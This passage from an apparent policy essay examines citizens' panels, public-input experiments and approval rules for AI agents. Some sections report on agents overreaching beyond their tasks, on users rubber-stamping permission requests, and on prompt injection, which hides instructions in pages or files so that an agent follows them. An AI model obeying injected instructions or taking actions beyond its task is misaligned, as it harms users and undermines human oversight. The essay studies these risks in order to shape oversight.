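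The options in the wearables forum have a related fault. All three in the table put participants in the position of the wearer. Participants could say how much control "I" should have over the glasses, but not whether a bystander should have any. They brought up bystanders anyway, which suggests that the questionnaire had left something out.

The lab relies on outside checks to keep the process fair. For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions in the live sessions. Stanford, not the companies, ran the event. These checks protect against a slanted briefing, but they do less to correct the choice of questions.

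### Whether company involvement biases the answers

Few results from the wearables forum were flattering to Meta. Nearly three-quarters of the American participants opposed the most autonomous glasses, and only 35.8 percent thought AI glasses would help them do what they want in daily life. After deliberation, 47.2 percent thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 54.4 percent of the Americans in the 2023 forum.

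There is also little sign that AI enthusiasts dominated the sample. On a typical day, 57.9 percent of the Americans spent no time using AI tools for work or school. Before the event, their views differed from the control group's on only two of the couple of dozen proposals, which chance could easily produce. Both proposals were about letting the glasses' own AI assistant set the rules, and participants disliked them more than the controls did. This comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that both groups share, though, such as a willingness to answer long surveys about technology.

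In all ten national samples for which the lab gives figures, from 2023 to 2025, participants were more positive about AI's impact on their lives after deliberating. This pattern deserves suspicion because, although participants may have learned about uses they hadn't known of, they may also have absorbed the outlook of a briefing that a technology company helped to prepare. The published before-and-after tables for the wearables forum don't subtract changes in the control group, but doing so wouldn't separate learning from the effect of slanted material anyway. To separate them, the lab could randomly give half the groups a briefing written by critics of the industry. If both halves ended up with the same views, the case for suspecting a slant would be much weaker.

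The moderating software needs a similar check. More than 90 percent of the American participants agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20 percent agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Meta's AI specialists have begun working with the lab to use AI to pick out themes from discussions as they happen. A company shouldn't supply the tool that summarises what people think of its products, even if the tool works well, because outsiders would have no reason to trust the summary.

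AI doesn't necessarily discourage people from taking part. In another survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 77.2 percent of 1,033 respondents said they would be more likely to join a community decision if an AI sent them a personalised report on how the decision would affect their household. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German respondents were more wary, but they were reacting to AI that ran the deliberation, and people may reasonably accept AI that helps them prepare without wanting it to run the discussion.

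### What the companies did with the answers

None of the six companies publicly promised to adopt the Industry-Wide Forum's recommendations. In its launch announcement, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab promised to publish the findings and hold webinars about them. It also said the companies would learn what users want, improve "product market fit" and gain "trust and legitimacy". In the lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*, Microsoft said it hoped to better understand public perspectives. A company would say the same about market research. That is acceptable for an advisory panel, but it becomes a problem if the company later presents the research as public consent.

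The companies also may not gain the trust they hope for. Kim, Dale and Tsoir are studying this question with data from Meta's 2023 forum, and they note that earlier research found mixed results on whether taking part in a panel builds trust in its sponsor.

The one product change that Meta has traced to a forum is the addition of mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds, in which the metaverse forum "played a direct role". Meta (2024) also said that the 2023 forum had been important in shaping its AI products, but not which ones or how. After feedback from outsiders, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to support independent research on the data, and the lab arranged calls to tell past participants how their input had been used. Meta's pages on the 2024 forum and the Industry-Wide Forum, both updated in March 2026, list findings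 but no changes to any agent.

Muse now needs approval for each purchase, as the Industry-Wide Forum's participants would have wanted, but this is weak evidence that the forum influenced Meta. OpenAI's Dots have the same rule, and any company that lets software spend its customers' money has strong reasons to ask them first, since otherwise it will face complaints and demands for refunds. Meta could settle the matter by publishing what it had planned before the forum and what it changed afterwards. Instead, it says that the forums often address long-term questions, so their effects may emerge over time and across several decisions. That may be true, but it also means that nobody can ever show that Meta ignored a forum.

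Defenders of these events can fairly reply that the alternative is usually no consultation at all. Companies control the default settings, so a panel that wants to change them has to reach the companies, and Landemore has called for scaling the forums up. Publishing the results also gives outsiders evidence they can use against a company. If Meta released glasses whose software determines when to record, critics could point out that 72.7 percent of the participants in Meta's own forum had opposed this. Lafont would give advisory panels this role, and published results can serve it even when the company that paid for the panel would rather ignore them. They are much less useful when they are reported only in phrases like "more open".

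The lab's associate director, Alice Siu, announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. In August 2026, the lab's list of its technology polls still included only the 2025 event. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* instead advertised an invitation-only symposium for 27 July, which was to produce guidelines for building safe agents. Industry leaders and experts would discuss trust, public knowledge of AI and the "obstacles people face in adopting AI". The list of those invited to submit papers did not include the public. The symposium's title implies that people's reluctance to use agents is something to overcome, although the forum's participants had given sensible reasons for it.

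## Citizens' assemblies on AI and public input to AI models

None of the companies in Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum had promised to act on its results. Public bodies and universities have also convened panels on AI, and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have tried to turn the public's views directly into rules for their models. Each of these projects should be judged by what changed as a result.

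### Snohomish County, Washington

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, which has about 870,000 residents and borders Seattle's county, held a citizens' assembly on how the county government should use AI. The county council had voted 3 to 1 in July 2025 to use an assembly. The idea came partly from articles by the reporter Nate Sanford, who had obtained thousands of pages of chat logs showing how officials in the city of Everett used ChatGPT. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), Everett and nearby Bellingham had used AI for press releases, contracts and replies to residents' emails.

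Accounts of the assembly's size differ. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a page from the non-profit that ran it, describes 40 residents starting work in May, while Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, gives the number as 29. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with the company Civic Marketplace, largely explains the gap. The organisers selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 helped to write the final recommendations. It is less clear when people left, because the same article quotes the lead organiser, Jillian Youngblood, describing "five tables of eight" at the second weekend, which would be all 40.

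Losing 11 of 40 members matters because dropouts are rarely random, and none of these accounts describes who left. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, which is less than Washington's minimum wage and far less than Austria's Good Council paid, so people who had to give up a shift may have found it hardest to stay.

The members voted anonymously, and a proposal needed more than 80 percent support to pass. With 29 members voting, that meant at least 24 votes, or 60 percent of the 40 people originally selected. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Only one was unanimous. It says that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, taking accuracy and accountability into account. That proposal was easy to support because any department is likely to say that the tool it chose meets the standard.

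The proposal on human review is more demanding. If an algorithm's output harms a resident, a county employee "shall manually verify the outcome and provide an avenue for appeal." More than 95 percent of members supported the proposal.

This goes further than Colorado's 2024 law, which offered human review only to people who appealed. In Snohomish County, an employee would have to check every adverse outcome, including those of residents who don't know they can complain. But the wording leaves unclear whether the check must happen before the decision takes effect. If an AI agent wrongly cancels a family's housing support and an employee corrects it three weeks later, the county has followed the rule, but the family may already have missed a rent payment. An employee who has to verify 200 refusals in a day might also approve them all. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about users who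 get too many approval requests.

Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes a broader recommendation that AI alone should never make decisions affecting people's rights or benefits. This would limit AI autonomy across a whole class of decisions. However, the article is a weak source for the recommendation's exact terms because it paraphrases them and includes a note that AI helped write it.

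Members could also ask questions that officials might not have thought of. Al Hleileh, the chief executive of Civic Marketplace and one of the experts who briefed them, says they asked whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about their permit, and what happens to their data if someone buys the vendor. Jared Mead, a councilmember, said the members probably knew more about AI than the council that would vote on their proposals. Both men had reasons to speak well of the event, but the questions are good, and the assembly's proposals on disclosure and regular audits address some of them.

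Youngblood also observed that separate groups of members came up with similar ideas, and took this as a sign that the ideas would appeal to the wider public. But all the groups had heard the same experts, as in the New Haven experiment.

The county's response since then is harder to establish. Before the assembly met, the council had agreed to receive the proposals, and The Herald expected it to state which ones it would implement and why. According to Sanford's *Cascade PBS reporting prompts "Civic Assembly" in Snohomish County*, the council said it intended to try to turn them into law. The members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognized their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). New America's announcement of an event in November, with Mead and another councilmember among the speakers, lists what the assembly approved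 but mentions nothing that the county has adopted. Local laws need drafting and public hearings, so the process may simply be slow. The documented result so far is a set of specific proposals before a council that has the power to enact them.

An outside evaluation may help. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America, which specialises in citizens' assemblies, as the evaluator. But FIDE also advised on the design, so it will partly be evaluating its own work.

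### French-speaking Switzerland

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly of November 2025 with the University of Geneva. Forty people met for four days over two weekends and produced 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records no promise by any public authority to respond to them. Two members of the national parliament spoke on the first day, but the participants finished with only a hope that politicians would receive the proposals well.

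The organisers published unusually good recruitment data. They sent 7,000 letters inviting people to complete a survey about AI and, if they wished, to volunteer. The survey was completed by 734 people, of whom 177 (2.5 percent of those invited) were willing and able to attend for four days.

| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
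| Right-wing (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The second draw corrected the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected the shortage of people on the political right. Nine out of ten people ignored the letter, so the first column does not represent the general public either. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI.

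According to the report's preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' closing remarks, the members "do not support AI making decisions in their place" and call for limits on AI systems' capacity to decide autonomously. The members proposed a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a label for human-made work and a tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs. Neither the preamble nor the proposals specify a decision that AI should not make alone. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a short summary for the public, nevertheless describes the proposals as centred partly on "meaningful human control".

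The members' proposal for lasting public funding for AI research deserves particular caution, because EPFL could benefit from it and an EPFL professor had helped brief them. They gave as examples EPFL, its sister university ETH Zurich and Apertus, a Swiss language model that the two helped develop. Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL's AI Center, had given the introductory talk on the first day, which covered Swiss initiatives, and spoke again on the second. The members may well have reached this view on the merits, and the survey had already found that 57 percent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10 percent for technology companies. Still, few people would accept a forum's recommendation to give Meta more money at face value if Meta had given the opening lecture.

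In an exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They didn't feel pushed, but people who have heard one main account of a subject can't easily notice what it left out. Members also said their view of AI had become more favourable, as participants in Stanford's polls had, and the same doubt about the briefing applies.

The assembly gave Swiss politicians a document that they can use or ignore. EPFL plans to look for ways to bring the proposals into future debates. That is reasonable for a university, which can't create a federal office, but it leaves nobody responsible for responding to the proposals.

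### Panels that met too late, in time, or not yet

Belgium ran its citizens' panel on AI between February and April 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends to describe what they wanted from AI in Europe. The EU's institutions had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved the text in March, before the panel had finished. The members could still comment on how governments should apply the Act, but it was too late to influence what it required. If they had wanted a maximum autonomy level for AI systems, they would have had to ask the EU to reopen a law it had just spent three years writing.

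Two British citizens' juries in 2019 were much better timed, because the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. The regulator and a patient safety research centre in Manchester asked the juries how much accuracy people should give up to get an explanation. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days.

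The jurors chose between three imaginary AI systems in four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching kidneys to transplant patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme. The most accurate system gave no explanation of its decisions, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between on both counts.

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues reported that jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy in the cases about job applicants and offenders. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to improve her next application or to show that the system was biased, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that the public may care less about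 explanations in healthcare than professionals often assume.

The regulator's guidance, published in 2020, drew on the juries and advises organisations to fit explanations to their context. This is the clearest link between a panel on AI and an official document, though the change was modest. The guidance isn't binding, and the regulator also consulted lawyers and engineers, who might have led it to the same advice.

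The juries are also a good model for a panel on AI agents because each option involved a trade-off. Almost everyone wants AI to be both accurate and explainable, and agents to be both fast and careful. The jurors had to give something up, so their answers show what they valued more, which a list of wishes wouldn't. However, the organisers fixed the trade-offs in advance, and real systems don't always force a choice between accuracy and explanation. A company could also make a safeguard look unattractive by exaggerating its drawbacks.

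In Ireland, a parliamentary committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025 and again in June 2026. The committee can only recommend a national assembly, which needs the government's backing and a resolution of parliament. The second call suggests that the first had not secured them. An assembly in Ireland would be especially informative because the government has to give reasons when it rejects an assembly's advice.

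### Are open consultations any better?

Governments more often ask the public about AI through open consultations, where anyone can comment. A 2025 comparison of Australia, Colombia and the United States found that less than 1 percent of each country's population took part. Officials made little effort to reach a wide range of people and responded to few comments, so commenters could seldom tell whether their input had made a difference.

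Low turnout is the less serious of these faults. The US government received about 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, or roughly one for every 34,000 people. Snohomish County's assembly had a similar ratio, with 29 members, or one for every 30,000 residents. The assembly's advantages are that it chose its members by lottery, gave them expert briefings and produced an agreed text. Most people who comment on a consultation already have a strong interest in the subject, and nobody has to reconcile conflicting submissions, such as those from a film studio and an AI company.

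Consultations also have advantages. No one is excluded by a draw, so an engineer who has found a flaw in a proposed rule can explain it in 30 pages, whereas a lottery would be very unlikely to select her for an assembly. Assemblies, like consultations, can go without a response, as the Swiss case shows. A government that ignores 10,000 letters may also ignore 40 people, though it is harder to misquote 40 people who have agreed on one list of recommendations.

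### How Anthropic turned public votes into training rules

In all these cases, the public's answer could take effect only if officials acted on it. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a more direct method called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles compiled by its staff. The experiment replaced that list with one from the public.

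About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, voted on rules for a chatbot through Polis, a website for large-scale voting on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on a rule, and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person, so each participant judged only a small part of the statements.

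Polis then sorted the participants by how they had voted, and found two groups that disagreed on some statements but agreed on most. To find rules with support in both, the researchers used a score that multiplies each group's level of agreement:

score = [(a₁ + 1) / (n₁ + 2)] × [(a₂ + 1) / (n₂ + 2)]

*n* is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement, and *a* is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement from ranking at the top because of only a few votes. If two people vote and both agree, that group's part of the score is 3/4 (0.75), lower than the 91/102 (0.89) for a statement that 90 out of 100 voters agree with.

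The researchers kept the high-scoring statements, merged those that overlapped and reworded them as instructions that could be used in training. They left out statements that split the groups. For example, people disagreed about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public constitution doesn't settle that question.

Training followed Anthropic's usual method. A model first writes an answer, criticises it against a principle from the constitution and revises it, and the researchers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices become the reward signal for a further round of training. The public therefore never judged the model's answers. A model applied the public's rules many thousands of times, and what the rules meant in practice depended on its interpretation.

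About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on each constitution and compared them. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with the largest differences for disability and physical appearance.

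These results suggest that a company can use the public's rules without making a worse product, which removes one reason not to consult the public. They are weaker evidence on whether public input makes much difference. The models may have behaved alike because ordinary Americans and Anthropic's staff want similar things from a chatbot, or because this kind of training is too coarse to pick up the differences. With one model per constitution, some of the gap in bias could also come from the wording of the rules rather than the values behind them.

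The experiment also wasn't a deliberative panel in the sense used here, so its result shouldn't be credited to deliberation. Participants gave quick reactions to statements without being briefed, hearing from experts or speaking to each other.

The public constitution, which was based on a thousand people's votes, had one traceable effect on a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added a principle from that constitution about being understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. Anthropic selected the principle from a long list and reported that adding it reduced stereotyping.

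### Two weeks and $10,000

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch et al., 2023) describes a process in which a large group answers open questions online, such as how an AI assistant should respond to someone who asks for medical advice. Participants rate samples of each other's answers, and software estimates how each participant would have rated the answers they didn't see. OpenAI's GPT-4 turns the points of agreement into draft policy clauses. Experts and a further round of participants revise the draft before a final vote.

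The researchers looked for "bridging" answers, those with support across social divides. One way to do this is to judge an answer by its support in the group that likes it least. This can give a different result from multiplying the groups' support, as two invented rules for AI agents show:

| Rule | Frequent users who agree | Other people who agree | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent may reorder household goods without asking | 95% | 60% | 0.57 | 60% |
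| An agent must ask before it signs up for a subscription | 74% | 74% | 0.55 | 74% |

The first rule ranks higher by the product and the second by the lowest support. Neither formula is wrong, but whoever chooses the formula, the groups and the cut-off partly controls what "the public" recommends. An operator should fix all three before anyone votes, just as a legislature should fix a referendum's threshold in advance.

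Konya and colleagues ran the process three times with Americans, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. It took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000, or less than $7 per person. Overall support for the three sets of guidelines was 75 to 81 percent and never fell below 70 percent in any of the age, religious, racial, educational or party groups they measured.

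At that price, a company could consult the public every time it planned to raise an agent's autonomy level. But the high support is partly a product of the method, which keeps only statements that nobody strongly objects to. People can agree that an assistant should "be careful with sensitive information" and still disagree about whether an agent should open their medical records to book an appointment. The process works best for finding common ground, but a decision about autonomy may depend on the points where people disagree.

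No developer had agreed to adopt the guidelines. The work received one of ten $100,000 grants that OpenAI awarded in 2023 for experiments in democratic input to AI, and OpenAI had made clear from the start that the experiments would not bind it. The experiments produced tools and papers, and in early 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build on them, but the company didn't replace any of its own rules with a grantee's.

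### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI came closer to doing so in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked several possible answers to each of a set of prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by how well they fitted its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, and looked at where the model's rankings differed from the participants'.

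They mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted possible changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected others. It published its reasoning and the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it did not address. Meta has not provided as good a record of how it used the input from any of its forums on agents.

OpenAI still designed, ran and interpreted the survey. The participants didn't deliberate, and OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which disagreements called for a change. A company may have good reasons to refuse a popular request, for instance if it would make the model easier to misuse. But nobody outside OpenAI could overrule a refusal, and people who disagreed with one had nowhere to appeal.

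The survey also dealt with what a model should say. The next version of the Model Spec, in September 2025, included a rule that agents should act within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI's staff wrote the rules for agents, and no panel had considered how wide that scope should be.

### The rules in force for Claude

Anthropic has moved further from its 2023 experiment. Its new constitution for general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, replaces the list of separate principles with long explanations of how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from Claude models and from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology, and the public did not vote on the text.

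Public input would also be harder to fit into this kind of document, an essay that balances safety, ethics and helpfulness, than into a list of principles. A principle that wins a vote can be added directly to a list, as the one on disability was. An essay needs an author, and a panel could at most ask for changes to particular passages.

Some of those passages concern autonomy. When Claude works alone on a long task, the constitution advises it to look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person, such as making its choices easy to reverse. It also tells Claude to take special care before destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the time. The advice is sensible, and a panel might well have endorsed it. But it also sets a default for how often millions of people's agents will stop and ask, and neither those people nor anyone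 their agents deal with helped choose it.

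## Which decisions about agents a panel could credibly make

How often an AI agent should stop and ask depends partly on how much people are prepared to lose and partly on how often the agent makes mistakes. Citizens chosen by lottery have some claim to speak for the public about acceptable losses, but they have no special insight into error rates, which somebody has to measure. A panel asked only whether agents should need approval for purchases has to guess how often agents make mistakes before it can apply its values, and a bad guess could produce a rule its own members wouldn't want.

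### What a panel would decide about a spending cap

The value questions in setting an autonomy limit are how much loss is tolerable, who should bear it, and what a person should decide even if an agent would decide better. For example, someone might want a person to choose her father's care home, and data on agents' error rates could not prove her wrong. The factual questions include how often agents fail, how much harm the failures cause, and whether asking for approval prevents them.

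An invented example shows how to divide the work. A shopping agent makes 10,000 purchases a month and gets 0.2 percent of them, or 20, wrong. It needs approval only for purchases above a cap. With a cap of $50, 20 unapproved mistakes cost at most $1,000 a month, and with a cap of $500 they cost at most $10,000. But the higher cap interrupts users less. If 3,000 purchases a month cost more than $50 and 200 cost more than $500, users get 3,000 approval requests under the lower cap and 200 under the higher one.

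Weighing 2,800 extra interruptions against $9,000 of possible losses is a job for the panel. Members could simply name a cap, but it would be better to say how much loss per purchase they accept, because the cap then follows from the error rate:

cap = accepted loss per purchase / error rate

If a panel accepts an average loss from errors of 10 cents per purchase, and the agent gets 0.2 percent of purchases wrong, the cap is $0.10 / 0.002, or $50. Engineers measure the error rate, and a regulator resets the cap when the rate changes, so the panel doesn't have to meet again. The cap rises to $100 if better software halves the rate to 0.1 percent, and falls to $25 if a bad update doubles it to 0.4 percent.

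The engineers' part isn't entirely neutral, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose half of the 20 mistakes are white washing machines instead of steel ones. A company that treats these as matters of taste would report an error rate of 0.1 percent and double its cap without improving the agent. The panel should therefore define a mistake before anyone counts them, perhaps by sorting a few dozen real cases.

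The panel should also decide who pays for mistakes. The loss averages ten cents per purchase, but it falls entirely on 20 people, and $50 matters much more to some of them than to others. If the company had to refund every mistake within a day, members might reasonably accept a higher cap.

### Whether people check what they approve

A spending cap protects users only if they notice a wrong purchase when the agent asks them to approve it. The best evidence on this comes from programmers, who use agents to write code and run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous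 command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic cited these results when it gave its agent more freedom. An automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, now replaces most approval requests by default. Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that the check outperforms people, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, but these facts don't easily explain so large a gap. Humans caught only six dangerous commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Software blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still missed 11 percent.

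Writing rules in advance may not stop an agent from exceeding its task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants first set rules for what an agent could do freely, had to ask about, or could not do. The agent then attempted 245 actions that went beyond its task. The rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and referred 199 to the participants, who approved 133. As a result, 60 percent of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40 and 46 percent in the experiment's other two groups. A panel that writes "the agent must ask" could make the same mistake, because its rule leaves the decision to someone who is busy and wants to finish the task.

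People have understandable reasons for not checking what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. Several had also seen agents do more than expected while staying within their permitted workspace, which a rule about permissions wouldn't catch.

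People can supervise an agent without approving each step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the coding agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. However, the experienced users interrupted it more often, at 9 percent of steps instead of 5. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits before starting work. People do seem to read the plans, though some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people redirect an agent midway as alternatives to a simple yes or no.

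Shoppers may be better than programmers at reviewing an agent's proposed actions. "Pay $340 for this washing machine" is easier to understand than a line of code, and the money is the shopper's own. But e-commerce accounted for at most a few percent of the agent activity in Anthropic's study, so usage data can't yet show whether shoppers do better.

The answer could change a panel's decision. In the invented example, lowering the cap from $500 to $50 sends users 2,800 more purchases to check each month, of which between five and six are wrong. If each mistake costs $200 on average and users catch them all, the lower cap saves about $1,120. If users catch only 13.6 percent, as the testers did, it saves about $150, and people answer nearly 3,700 requests for every mistake they stop. A panel might choose the lower cap if told to assume perfect checking, but prefer the higher cap and a refund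 guarantee if given the testers' figure.

### Where values and facts don't separate

The formula for the cap suits small, common, independent mistakes but works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the worst thing a shopping agent can do is give a criminal access to someone's savings, causing a $100,000 loss. If this has never happened in a year of 120,000 purchases, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by the number of purchases, or 1 in 40,000. The expected loss could then be as high as $2.50 per purchase, 25 times what the panel accepted. An average is also the wrong measure here, because the whole loss falls on one person.

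Attackers can also cause many failures at once. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent reading it follows them. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models with the automated check switched on. But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so they can't rule out a low success rate. A single method that worked could reach thousands of users on the same day. For harms like these, a panel would do better to decide what the agent may access at all, because a rule such as a ban on access to savings accounts doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the agent fails.

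Experts also disagree about what agents can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes 50 percent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts built on this measure greatly exaggerate how well AI does real work. One extrapolation gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure in OpenAI's data on work inside the company, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes.

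Much of the difference comes from the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs are messier and agents do worse on messy work. The extrapolation is also other people's work, and Naam's critics question the index behind it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), finds that the estimated speed of improvement is fairly solid, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

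A panel can decide who bears the burden of proof in this dispute, but it couldn't resolve the dispute itself in a few weekends and shouldn't try. Members might decide that a cap stays where it is until the company shows that a higher one is safe, or that the company may raise it until someone shows harm. That is a choice about risk, and experts in measurement have no better claim to make it than anyone else.

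Secret evidence is harder to deal with. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access for an outsider and judged how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. METR had at least secured the right to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

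If a panel on agents received only METR's conclusions, it would have to trust METR's judgment. If members saw the evidence under a promise of secrecy, they could judge it for themselves, but they couldn't give outsiders their full reasons, so the panel would fail the test of accountability. The panel could instead refuse to loosen a limit unless the public can see the supporting evidence. Companies would then have to decide whether a higher autonomy level is worth revealing their secrets.

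### Four jobs for a panel

A government or company might ask a panel to state values, diagnose an incident, choose an emergency response or review how an institution behaved. One view is that panels are well suited to stating values and reviewing institutions, but should leave diagnosis and emergency response to others.

There is a strong case against asking citizen panels to diagnose faults in agents. If an agent orders the same fridge 40 times, somebody has to find the fault within hours, and describing an unrepaired weakness to 150 people could help criminals exploit it. Lay people can decide difficult questions of fact, as criminal juries do. But a trial takes place months after the event, with lawyers on both sides, while a faulty agent does more damage with every day of deliberation.

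Emergencies move too fast for a panel to deliberate, but it can decide beforehand what officials may do in one. It might allow a regulator to suspend all unapproved purchases by agents for 72 hours after a serious incident, provided that the regulator publishes its reasons and seeks new authority to extend the suspension. Officials could then act quickly within limits that citizens had helped to set. Because nobody can foresee every emergency, the panel should also say who can authorise an exception. Otherwise, a regulator facing an unforeseen emergency would have to exceed its powers or wait.

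Panels seem to be good at stating values when they have to weigh specific drawbacks, such as dollars lost against the number of interruptions. The broadest statements from the Swiss and Snohomish County assemblies were too vague for an engineer to know what to build. The British juries of 2019 were more useful because they had to give something up.

A panel can judge whether a company kept a promise and whether customers should accept its excuse. But it can't find out by itself what happened, so it depends on auditors and on records that the company may not want to share. People who know that a decision turned out badly also tend to judge it too harshly. The members who wrote a rule shouldn't review it either. The French convention's low rating of the government's response, for example, came from people judging the fate of their own proposals. A new panel would be more credible if an auditor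 gave it an account of the facts and showed it what the company knew at the time.

### Keeping up with the models

A panel's facts can go out of date before it reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *m* months, the length of task that models can handle therefore grows by a factor of:

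growth = 2^(m / 3.6)

| Process | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' assembly, first session to last | 17 weeks | 2.1 times |
| An assembly lasting nine months | 9 months | 5.7 times |
| Snohomish County, from the council's vote to the members' report | 12 months | 10 times |

The doubling time itself changes. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run value at 196 days. At that rate, time horizons would grow 2.6 times during a nine-month assembly. A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can finish, mostly in software, not how long people leave it to work alone, so a sixfold rise does not make a shopping agent six times safer or more dangerous. In the usage data that The Decoder describes, the longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled in three months, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

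Companies can change an agent's level of autonomy faster than any of these measures. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that automated checks would replace most approval requests in its coding agent, and the new default applied to many subscribers a week later. A nine-month assembly that started in January to consider how often such an agent should ask for approval would have reported after the default had changed.

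Values probably change more slowly, as the wearables forum's answers about future glasses suggest. A panel's decision could therefore last if its members worded it so that it didn't depend on this year's models.

Fixed rules can remain appropriate over time when the reason for them doesn't depend on how well agents perform. A ban on opening credit accounts without the user's approval is easy to understand and enforce, and it makes sense as long as people want to choose their own debts. A fixed $50 cap can become too strict or too loose as agents' reliability changes.

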